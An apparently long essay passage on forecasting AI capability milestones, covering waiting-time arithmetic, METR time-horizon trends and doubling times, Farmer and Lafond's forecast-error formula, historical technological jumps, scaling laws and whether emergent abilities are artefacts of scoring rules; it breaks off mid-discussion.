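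People remember the historical cases because they were surprising, so those cases are a biased sample. In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, one user asked whether AI hadn't had the opposite problem, since it had been "ten years away" for longer than the user had been alive. To measure how often experts wrongly call a technology distant, we would need a list of every technology they called distant, including the ones that really were. Suppose experts say 100 inventions are fifty years away, and three arrive within five years. All the famous anecdotes would come from those three, even though the experts were right about the other 97.

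Fermi's case isn't even clearly a mistake, since a single 10% surprise doesn't refute a forecaster.

Still, the cases refute the argument that a breakthrough can't be close because the experts don't see it coming. The claim about alarms could be true even if forecasts are well calibrated, because it concerns whether people will act together on a warning. I'm less convinced that opinion can't move without an alarm, because the dates AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence moved much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

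### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose discoveries of some kind arrive completely at random, at a constant average rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Nobody can say when the next one will come. The chance of at least one within *t* years is nonetheless exact:

chance = 1 − e^(−0.2t)

This gives 18% within one year, 63% within five and 86% within ten. A forecaster who gave these figures for many such fields would be well calibrated, because about 18 in every 100 fields would see a discovery in the first year. So the claim that nobody can predict discoveries doesn't rule out giving sound probabilities for them.

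Under this rule, a discovery may come with very little warning, because it never becomes overdue. After five years of waiting, the chance of one in the next year is still 18%, the same as at the start. That probability is enough for an insurance policy, but it can't tell anyone a year in advance that a discovery is coming.

The rate also has to be estimated from past discoveries. If a field made four major discoveries in the past twenty years, the best estimate is 0.2 a year, but with only four events a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.5. The chance of a discovery within five years could then be anywhere from 24% to 92%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly says that fundamental AI breakthroughs are rare, so there are few data on them and they are hard to predict from past trends. Statistical studies of benchmarks suggest that sudden large jumps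 are unlikely, but the report describes this evidence as very limited.

A milestone is much easier to forecast if it needs many small advances instead of one large one. If these advances come one after another, and each takes a random time of the kind just described, their average times add up but the random delays partly cancel, because a slow step is often offset by a quick one. With *n* independent steps of the same average length, the standard deviation of the total time (a measure of its spread) is the average total divided by √*n*. For 25 steps, that is a fifth of the average.

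The table shows what this means for a milestone that is five years away on average.

| Number of equal steps | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of outcomes | Chance of arrival within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 3 months to 15 years | 18% |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 1.7 to 9.7 years | 1% |
| 25 | 1 year | 3.5 to 6.8 years | Almost 0% |

The date of the milestone has become easier to predict, even though no single step has. Finished steps also give warning that the milestone is near. When 20 of the 25 are done, the remaining five should take about a year.

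This result depends heavily on the steps being equal and independent. If one hard step takes four years on average and the other 24 share the remaining year, the standard deviation goes back up to four years. Shared delays don't cancel out. A funding crash that doubled the length of every step would double the total, however many steps there were.

### A few large innovations or many small ones

It is hard to tell from the evidence which row of the table AI belongs in. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many of the improvements that developers had made to language model training and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved only a little. Together they increased training efficiency by a factor of less than ten, which was roughly 10% of the total improvement at the amounts of compute developers were using in 2023.

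The paper attributes most of the rest to innovations whose benefits grow with compute, chiefly the switch from older neural networks to the transformer. This looks much more like one large step than 25 equal ones. But the result depends on extrapolating from smaller experiments to the scale of leading models. The paper also finds that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which old algorithm the analyst compares against, so there may be no single correct figure.

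A much smaller study had a similarly lopsided result. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent ran its own experiments to improve a program that classifies small images. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, and about four-fifths of that came from the first idea the agent accepted. Most of the remaining gain came from adjusting the training settings. I wouldn't read much into this, because the study covers only one agent on one task. That first idea was also to add a feedforward layer, a standard part of transformers, so the program was bound to improve a lot.

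If AI progress has depended on a few large innovations, why have so many of its trends been fairly smooth? One possible answer is that a large innovation can take years to pay off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts with the usual model, in which ability equals the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute:

C = A × T

Here a sudden doubling of A immediately doubles ability. The paper argues that this is wrong, because algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. In its extreme alternative, better algorithms raise ability only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose A is 10 and T is 20. Ability is the smaller of the two, 10. If a breakthrough then raises A to 1,000, ability rises only to 20, and after that it grows only as fast as developers add compute.

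The truth is presumably somewhere between the two models. But if the alternative is even partly right, a forecaster can miss the discovery and still predict much of what follows, because companies plan their compute years ahead. Nobody could have scheduled the invention of the transformer, but its benefits arrived over several years as developers trained larger models, and researchers could fit scaling laws to the gains. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that developers have to make new methods work well with existing hardware and software. It suggests that if current AI needs a major conceptual breakthrough to overcome its limits, putting it into practice could take many years.

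I would not count on this delay. If developers already have far more compute than their algorithms can use, a better algorithm could raise ability almost immediately. In the example above, ability would have jumped a hundredfold if T had already been 1,000.

So the table's bottom row is probably a reasonable guide to milestones that existing methods can reach with more compute and many small refinements. The top row is a better guide to a milestone that needs another idea as important as the transformer, although the date would become less uncertain once somebody found the idea.

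### Can AI models predict discoveries?

MacIntyre expected that computers able to simulate human behaviour would be no better than people at predicting radical innovations. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar claim using CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The advances came from leading journals, popular AI papers and benchmark leaderboards. The main results cover advances that appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

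Six models answered four kinds of question. They had to judge whether a specific advance would happen by a given date, choose which of four methods would achieve it, propose their own method, and predict when the advance would happen. GPT-5.4 was the best at choosing methods.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Range across all six models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 49.1% | 45.3% to 52.6% | 50% |
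| Which of four methods? | 79.2% | 43.4% to 79.2% | 25% |
| Propose a method (out of 10) | 5.04 | 3.26 to 5.04 | – |
| Median error in the date | 6.5 months late | 4 to 26 months late | – |

The contrast between choosing a method and proposing one fits MacIntyre's argument. Whoever wrote the four options already knew the discovery, so the models only had to recognise it in a list. When the models had to propose a method themselves, they wrote plausible plans that rarely matched what scientists went on to do. GPT-5.4 scored only 3.3 out of 10 for that match.

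The other results are harder to interpret. The models did no better than a coin toss at predicting whether an advance would happen, and they were badly overconfident, with stated confidence differing from accuracy by 16 to 31 percentage points on average. But GPT-5.4 did almost as badly, at about 50%, on advances from before its cutoff, even though the answers could have been in its training data, so the test can't be measuring foresight alone. Many of the questions are also extremely specific. One comes close to asking for the content of the discovery, because it asks whether a method will show that drugs favouring one step of a chemical exchange at an opioid receptor boost pain relief in mice without certain side effects.

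The late dates have the same flaw as the fire alarm stories, because the set includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's knowledge ended in August 2025, so its dates for advances after that could be at most about seven months too early but any number of years too late. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would appear to underestimate the pace of progress if tested only on advances that happened soon. Wu and colleagues also report that always guessing the average date of the later advances would have beaten every model, but nobody could have known that average beforehand.

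Some of their evidence does suggest that models expect progress to be slower than it is. In April 2026 they asked models when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. It took one month, and every model had predicted longer. This is a milestone in the ordinary sense, and forecasting it doesn't require guessing which method will reach it, but it is only one case.

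The models did much better at dating advances in AI than in other sciences. Their average score was 0.48 out of 1 in AI, against 0.20 in chemistry and 0.24 in physics. If every guess within a field had been wrong by the same amount, those scores would mean errors of about 7 months for AI, 16 for chemistry and 14 for physics. The AI questions included leaderboard results, which may be easier to extrapolate than laboratory findings. The models may also have more information about AI.

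Wu and colleagues gave human participants and one model, GPT-4o, the same background material on 100 AI advances. The participants judged correctly whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right method 67% of the time, against 40%. GPT-4o is an old model, and the participants answered after many of the advances had already happened. They were supposed to skip any they recognised, but half-remembered news probably helped them. If even part of their lead is real, informed people can predict to some extent which advances are coming.

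## Nonlinear trends and how forecast errors grow

Informed people may have some sense of which advances are coming, but a milestone forecast also needs a date, which forecasters usually get by extending a trend. The standard objection is that AI progress is nonlinear. "Nonlinear" can describe at least four patterns, and they reduce a forecast's accuracy by very different amounts.

### What "nonlinear" can mean

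Among nonlinear trends, steady exponential growth causes forecasters the least trouble. If a time horizon doubles every six months, it goes from 1 hour to 4 in the first year and from 4 to 16 in the second. This curve steepens on an ordinary graph but is straight on a logarithmic scale, where a forecaster can extend the line. Someone who expects the second year to add three hours, as the first did, will predict 7 hours instead of 16, even though the growth rate hasn't changed.

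Scores on a test with a maximum tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose the odds that a model answers correctly rise ninefold every year. Its score would go from about 1% to 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% over four years. The percentages would rise slowly at first, jump by 40 points in each of the next two years, and then level off. On a logarithmic scale, the odds would form a straight line. The S-shape may partly explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

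An S-curve is much harder to forecast when nobody knows its maximum. Percentages stop at 100, but time horizons have no obvious limit. Suppose two S-curves start at 1 hour with almost the same growth rate, but one levels off at 100 hours and the other at 1,000. After three doubling times they reach about 7.5 and 7.9 hours, a difference far too small for any current test to detect. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve, because small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the maximum.

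A one-off jump is a sudden gain after which progress continues at its old rate. If horizons had been doubling every seven months and a breakthrough quadrupled them at once, every later milestone would arrive 14 months earlier than forecast. The error wouldn't grow after that, and a forecaster could correct it by restarting the trend line from the new level, but people would still have 14 fewer months to prepare.

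A lasting change of slope is worse, because the error compounds. Suppose forecasters expect a doubling every seven months but the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months. After one year the true value will be three times the forecast, after two years nine times, and after three years 29 times. Usually nobody announces such a change, so forecasters have to detect it in noisy data before they can redraw the line.

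Whether a trend looks straight also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, so it is unclear what "AI is improving exponentially" means. METR's method, for example, assumes that a task gets harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

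Forecasting a milestone such as "a time horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks" doesn't require equal units, since the forecaster only has to predict one reading on one scale. But Fithian's result gives a reason why the trend line might bend. The best models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the speed-up in those years may reflect the tasks more than the models. The easy stretch can't explain why horizons have kept doubling quickly since then.

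### When a trend will reach a target

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be its present value times 2^(t/d). Setting that equal to the target and taking logarithms to base 2, which count doublings, gives the date:

t = d × log₂(target / present)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, put the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times as long, or 2.63 doublings. The formula therefore gives 9.5 months to reach a working-month horizon, or early September 2027. If the doubling time returned to the seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, reaching that horizon would take about 18 months.

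| Target | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| Two working months (334 hours) | 13 months | 25 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |

Doubling the target adds only one doubling time to the wait, so defining a working month as 180 hours instead of 150 moves the date by only about a month at the faster rate. The doubling time matters much more because it multiplies the whole wait, so an error in it shifts the date by more months when the target is further away.

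A wrong starting value shifts every date by the same amount. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, examines what happens if METR has misjudged how long its tasks take people. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

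In the formula, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the working-month date by one month, and changing the starting value by a factor of 2.3 moves it by more than four months. Neither shift would ruin a forecast. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

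The 3.6-month doubling time also depends on how the analyst fits the trend. The best horizon was about 1 hour in March 2025 and 27 hours twenty months later. Using only those two points gives 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is slower than METR's fitted trend. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month in 11 months instead of 9.5. METR changed its tasks between the two readings, which is another reason to treat both figures as approximate.

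### How errors grow with distance

The formula gives a date but no error bars. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) works out how wide the error bars should be for technology costs. It starts with three ways of generating power. After inflation, the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive, and coal showed no long-term trend. A sceptic could ask why solar and coal shouldn't swap trends over the next twenty years. To address this, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts using only the data available at various past dates, then measured the forecast errors.

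Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + shock

In a random walk, shocks accumulate, so the gain from a lucky year is permanent. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest value and adds the average yearly change. Someone who fits a single line through all the data instead assumes that a lucky year has no lasting effect and that costs will soon return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random-walk method was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

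They then derived the size of the error to expect:

average of (error / K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

τ is the forecast horizon in years, m is the number of past yearly changes used to make the forecast, and K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The τ term in the bracket comes from future shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The τ²/m term comes from misestimating the drift, because a small error in the yearly rate repeats every year. The fraction in front accounts for K also being an estimate, and it is close to 1 unless there are very few data.

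Taking the square root gives the typical error, measured in yearly shocks:

| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.7 |

The two terms in the bracket are equal when τ equals m. If a forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, its accuracy therefore depends mainly on having the slope right.

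The cost of transistors, for example, fell by about 39% a year, with a typical yearly shock of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. A ten-year forecast based on twenty past changes would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Because transistor costs fell so fast, that error amounts to only two years of progress. A planner who wanted to know roughly when transistors would reach a certain price could have used the forecast.

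The test covered 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each using only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the theory predicted, and after rescaling they followed the same distribution for all the technologies. The simple formula slightly underestimates the errors because good years tend to follow good years. An extended version allows for this, and they used it to estimate, for example, a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Some technologies' trends changed slope during the period. The measured errors include these breaks, which were not large or frequent enough to make forecasting hopeless.

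The selection of technologies relied partly on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because these showed no significant improvement over their full records. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results change little when they add or remove data, but the test is still a better guide to trends that continued than to the chance that a trend will continue.

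Instead of extending a trend over time, a forecaster can track whatever drives it. Wright's law links a technology's cost to how much of it the world has produced so far, much as some AI forecasters link ability to compute. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to Farmer and Lafond's paper, compared the two approaches. In most cases, their errors had the same sign and a similar size. When extending the trend over time went badly wrong, Wright's law usually did too, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it appears.

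The formula should have the same general form for AI, but its numbers may differ. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the set, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, which suggests wide error bars for time horizons. The records for AI are also short. If horizons began growing faster in 2024, the new trend is less than three years old, and any forecast for 2030 extends it for longer than it has been observed.

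### Jumps in the historical record

A random walk allows for shocks of ordinary size, but the jump in explosive power that came with the atomic bomb was far larger. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search by the research group AI Impacts for such jumps. Grace measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Across 37 technological trends, ten events were clearly worth more than a century of progress, and another five were clearly worth between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too messy for the departure to stand out. Because the project went looking for jumps, these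 counts can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary trend has one.

Some of the biggest jumps were predictable. The fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was by ship for most of history, and later by plane. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was about 500 years ahead of the trend in speed, according to a table by AI Impacts (2015). But a missile has to travel at several thousand miles an hour to cross the Atlantic unpowered. Rockets had been improving faster than planes, so Grace thinks anyone following both trends could have predicted a jump once rockets had the range.

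The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was similar. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the record for the fastest ocean crossing until they could fly far enough. When they could, years of gains in speed showed up in the record all at once.

AI could have thresholds like this. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent that can't finish a two-week project doesn't change the shortest time in which anyone can finish it. Once an agent can finish one, that time might fall from two weeks to a few days. A forecaster who had been tracking agents' reliability could have seen this coming.

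Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Their progress surprised even specialists, who thought the leading theory ruled out superconduction at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature, in 1987 a related one passed 90 degrees, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The jump began a faster trend, a pattern Grace sees often. The early Egyptian pyramids are another example. The tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13, and then the Egyptians built up to 146.5 metres within about a century. A forecaster who extended that new trend would also have been wrong, because nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

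The size of a jump can depend on the trend the analyst compares it with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace puts it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that steeper curve.

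How large an advance looks can also depend on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was an enormous advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

### METR's November 2026 update

Time horizons are probably the closest AI equivalent to the cost records that Farmer and Lafond used. To measure them, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length, and reads the time horizon off that curve. The professionals are new to each task, so a "two-hour task" would often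 take less time for someone who already knew the project.

In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the kind of curve that self-reinforcing growth might produce. By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy. METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In May METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

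The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as open-ended tasks that can't be graded automatically. On the longer tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation problems, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes the result as about a working week, although 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days. Faisal also notes that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

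The models did worse on work that needs judgment. One task was to design new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated arguments in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, along with a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

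Models' judgment has improved too. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But there are too few such tasks, and the grading scale is too coarse, to calculate a doubling time for judgment.

This limits what we can forecast from the 3.6 months. AI companies now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and gets a reward for succeeding. This works best when a program can check the answer, so models may improve much faster at checkable tasks than at others.

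Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI to argue that the gap between METR's time horizons and those on real work is already very large. According to Faisal's summary of the figures, models at Google have a horizon of about 9 minutes on real work at 80% success, and those at OpenAI about 16 minutes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for matching models are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

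If AI improves at the same rate on checkable work and real work, a forecaster can treat this gap as a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. But by Naam's calculation the gap has roughly tripled since June, which would mean that AI is improving more slowly at real work and no fixed delay can correct the forecast. The comparison is rough, because the longer horizons are extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, and some of the tasks that staff set may have been impossible for anyone. Still, the gap is a good reason not to read "a working month by September 2027" as a forecast about ordinary office work.

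### Cotra's forecast for 2026

An unusually careful forecaster has already misjudged the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra thought the pace might have picked up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

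Five weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The record had more than doubled in a single release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the interval was so wide. METR had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon and one with a 60-hour horizon would have scored quite similarly on so few tasks.

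Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally but still thought the January forecast was much too low. She no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

The threshold formula shows how much that guess depended on the slope. In the remaining ten months, a 12-hour time horizon would grow to 32 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to about 60 if it doubled every 131 days, the rate METR had just calculated for models since 2023. To pass 100 hours, it would have to double every 3.3 months or less.

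METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median and far below 100 hours, so the January forecast may well have been sound and the revision an overreaction to one noisy result. This isn't certain, because the November tasks are different, and the same models might have scored much higher on the old ones. Cotra had also predicted that METR would struggle to build tasks that could measure such long horizons, and the year still had several weeks left.

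Cotra also doubts that time horizons will mean much for longer tasks. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, but a team can divide up a month-long project, and a year-long project may be mostly a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. AI would then reach the one-working-year horizon in the table above much sooner than the formula predicts. Cotra thinks this division of labor probably won't fully work, because somebody has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it up.

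### Why a change of slope is noticed late

The February result could have been a lucky score on a handful of tasks, a one-off jump, or the start of a faster trend. If the score was lucky, later models would fall back to the old trend line. If it was a one-off jump, they would run parallel to that line, and if the trend is now faster, they would keep pulling away from it. The February result fits all three explanations, and only results from later models can distinguish them.

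A rough calculation shows how long that can take. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6. After three months, horizons would be only 1.3 times as long as under the old trend. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so the true value could easily have been twice as high. The upper end of that interval is about 2.3 times the estimate, and horizons would take almost nine months to exceed the old trend by that factor. By then, they would have grown more than fivefold. With the wider interval for Opus 4.6, it would take a year and a half.

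In practice, analysts can do better than this because they have several models to compare, and some errors, such as a badly timed task, affect every model in much the same way. But METR needs at least a week or two to test a model, and the companies decide when a new one is available to test.

Forecasters can respond faster to a change in trend by using only recent data, but their estimate becomes less certain. In METR's January revision, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The long average hides any recent change, and the shortest window relies on few models. Even the estimate since 2023 had an interval from 107 to 161 days. The revision's change of tasks added more uncertainty, because the old set had given 165 days for the period since 2023.

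In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025, and described progress as only somewhat faster than before. Five months later, METR's estimate for the whole period since the start of 2024 was shorter, at 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones.

Other measures have the same problem. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on another, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of earlier data and might have missed one.

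Access to a company's internal evidence reduces forecast uncertainty less than one might expect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) drew on such evidence, most of which Anthropic then removed from the published version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval from about 1.3 to three times as fast. If time horizons had been doubling every seven months and their growth then sped up by an equally uncertain factor, a time horizon of one working month could be 6 to 14 months away, even after a full year of observing the new trend.

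## Predicting a model's abilities before it is trained

A company can estimate its next model's abilities before training it, by training much smaller models in the same way and measuring how they improve with size. A forecaster who extends a trend across released models has to wait for the next release to get new data.

### Fitting a scaling law

Forecasts usually start from the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually came next. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, and at a loss of 1.0, about 37%.

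Loss falls quite regularly as training compute grows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this form of the scaling law:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to their data. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. However much compute is used, the loss can't fall below c, which is above zero because many sentences could reasonably continue in several ways.

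To make a forecast, the company trains several small models, fits the three constants, and puts the large model's planned compute into the formula. Suppose three small models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, finish with losses of 2.00, 1.80 and 1.64. The loss fell by 0.20 and then by 0.16, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 80% as much as the previous one did. Four more tenfold increases would bring the loss to 1.26, and further increases would bring it closer to a floor of 1.00.

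Small measurement errors grow when extrapolated that far. If the third model's loss had been measured as 1.65, the same calculation would have given 1.34, and the error in the prediction would have been eight times the error in the measurement. More small runs reduce this problem, provided they all use the methods planned for the large one.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

GPT-4 was too big for OpenAI to try many settings on the full model, so the company needed to predict its performance from smaller training runs. It fitted a formula relating loss to training compute, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training started, and without looking at partial results, OpenAI used the formula to predict very accurately the model's final loss on internal company code that was not in the training data.

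A loss figure doesn't tell anyone what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast its success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the pass rate roughly follows its own power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. When the left side is 2.3, the typical pass rate is 10%. Multiplying compute by enough to halve the left side raises the pass rate to 32%, and multiplying compute by the same factor again raises it to 56%.

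OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its performance on each group, based on models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

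This method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, since nobody can fit a curve to pass rates of zero. That excludes the harder problems, which are often the ones a forecaster most wants to know about. OpenAI also chose which predictions to publish and kept GPT-4's compute secret, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise.

The same report includes a trend that reversed, on a task called Hindsight Neglect. The model reads about a bet and decides whether it was worth taking. Paying $10 for a 5% chance of winning $100 is a bad bet, even if the person happens to win, because it returns $5 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, then gets a case where the outcome doesn't match the odds. A model that has picked up the rule "winning means it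 was a good bet" will get this case wrong. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

### Why a low loss doesn't settle which skills appear

A model can learn a skill with almost no visible change in its loss curve, because loss averages over all the text in a test set and most of that text has little to do with any one skill. If one token in 10,000 depends on being able to multiply, and the model's typical probability for those tokens rises from 1% to 90%, its average loss falls by only 0.00045.

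Loss predicts ability better when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of research on small models, describes evidence that loss then corresponds to ability even across models of different size and design. Changing the data weakens the connection. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on a question-answering test called CoQA. The models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. Companies face this problem in practice because they try to improve their training data with each generation of models.

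### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, scores for versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero as training compute grew over several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, models from three families did no better than guessing at around 10²² operations but far better at 3 to 5 × 10²³.

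An instructive case for forecasters is Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands how a word's meaning depends on the sentence. Given one example to learn from, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was limiting it, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

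In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the scoring rule. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples, over 92% of the abilities listed as emergent appeared under just two rules, neither of which gives credit for getting closer to the right answer. One requires the whole answer to match the target exactly, and the other requires the model's first choice among the options to be correct.

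Such a rule can produce a jump. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a task right and failures at different steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is its success rate per step raised to the tenth power.

| Success on each step | Average number of steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

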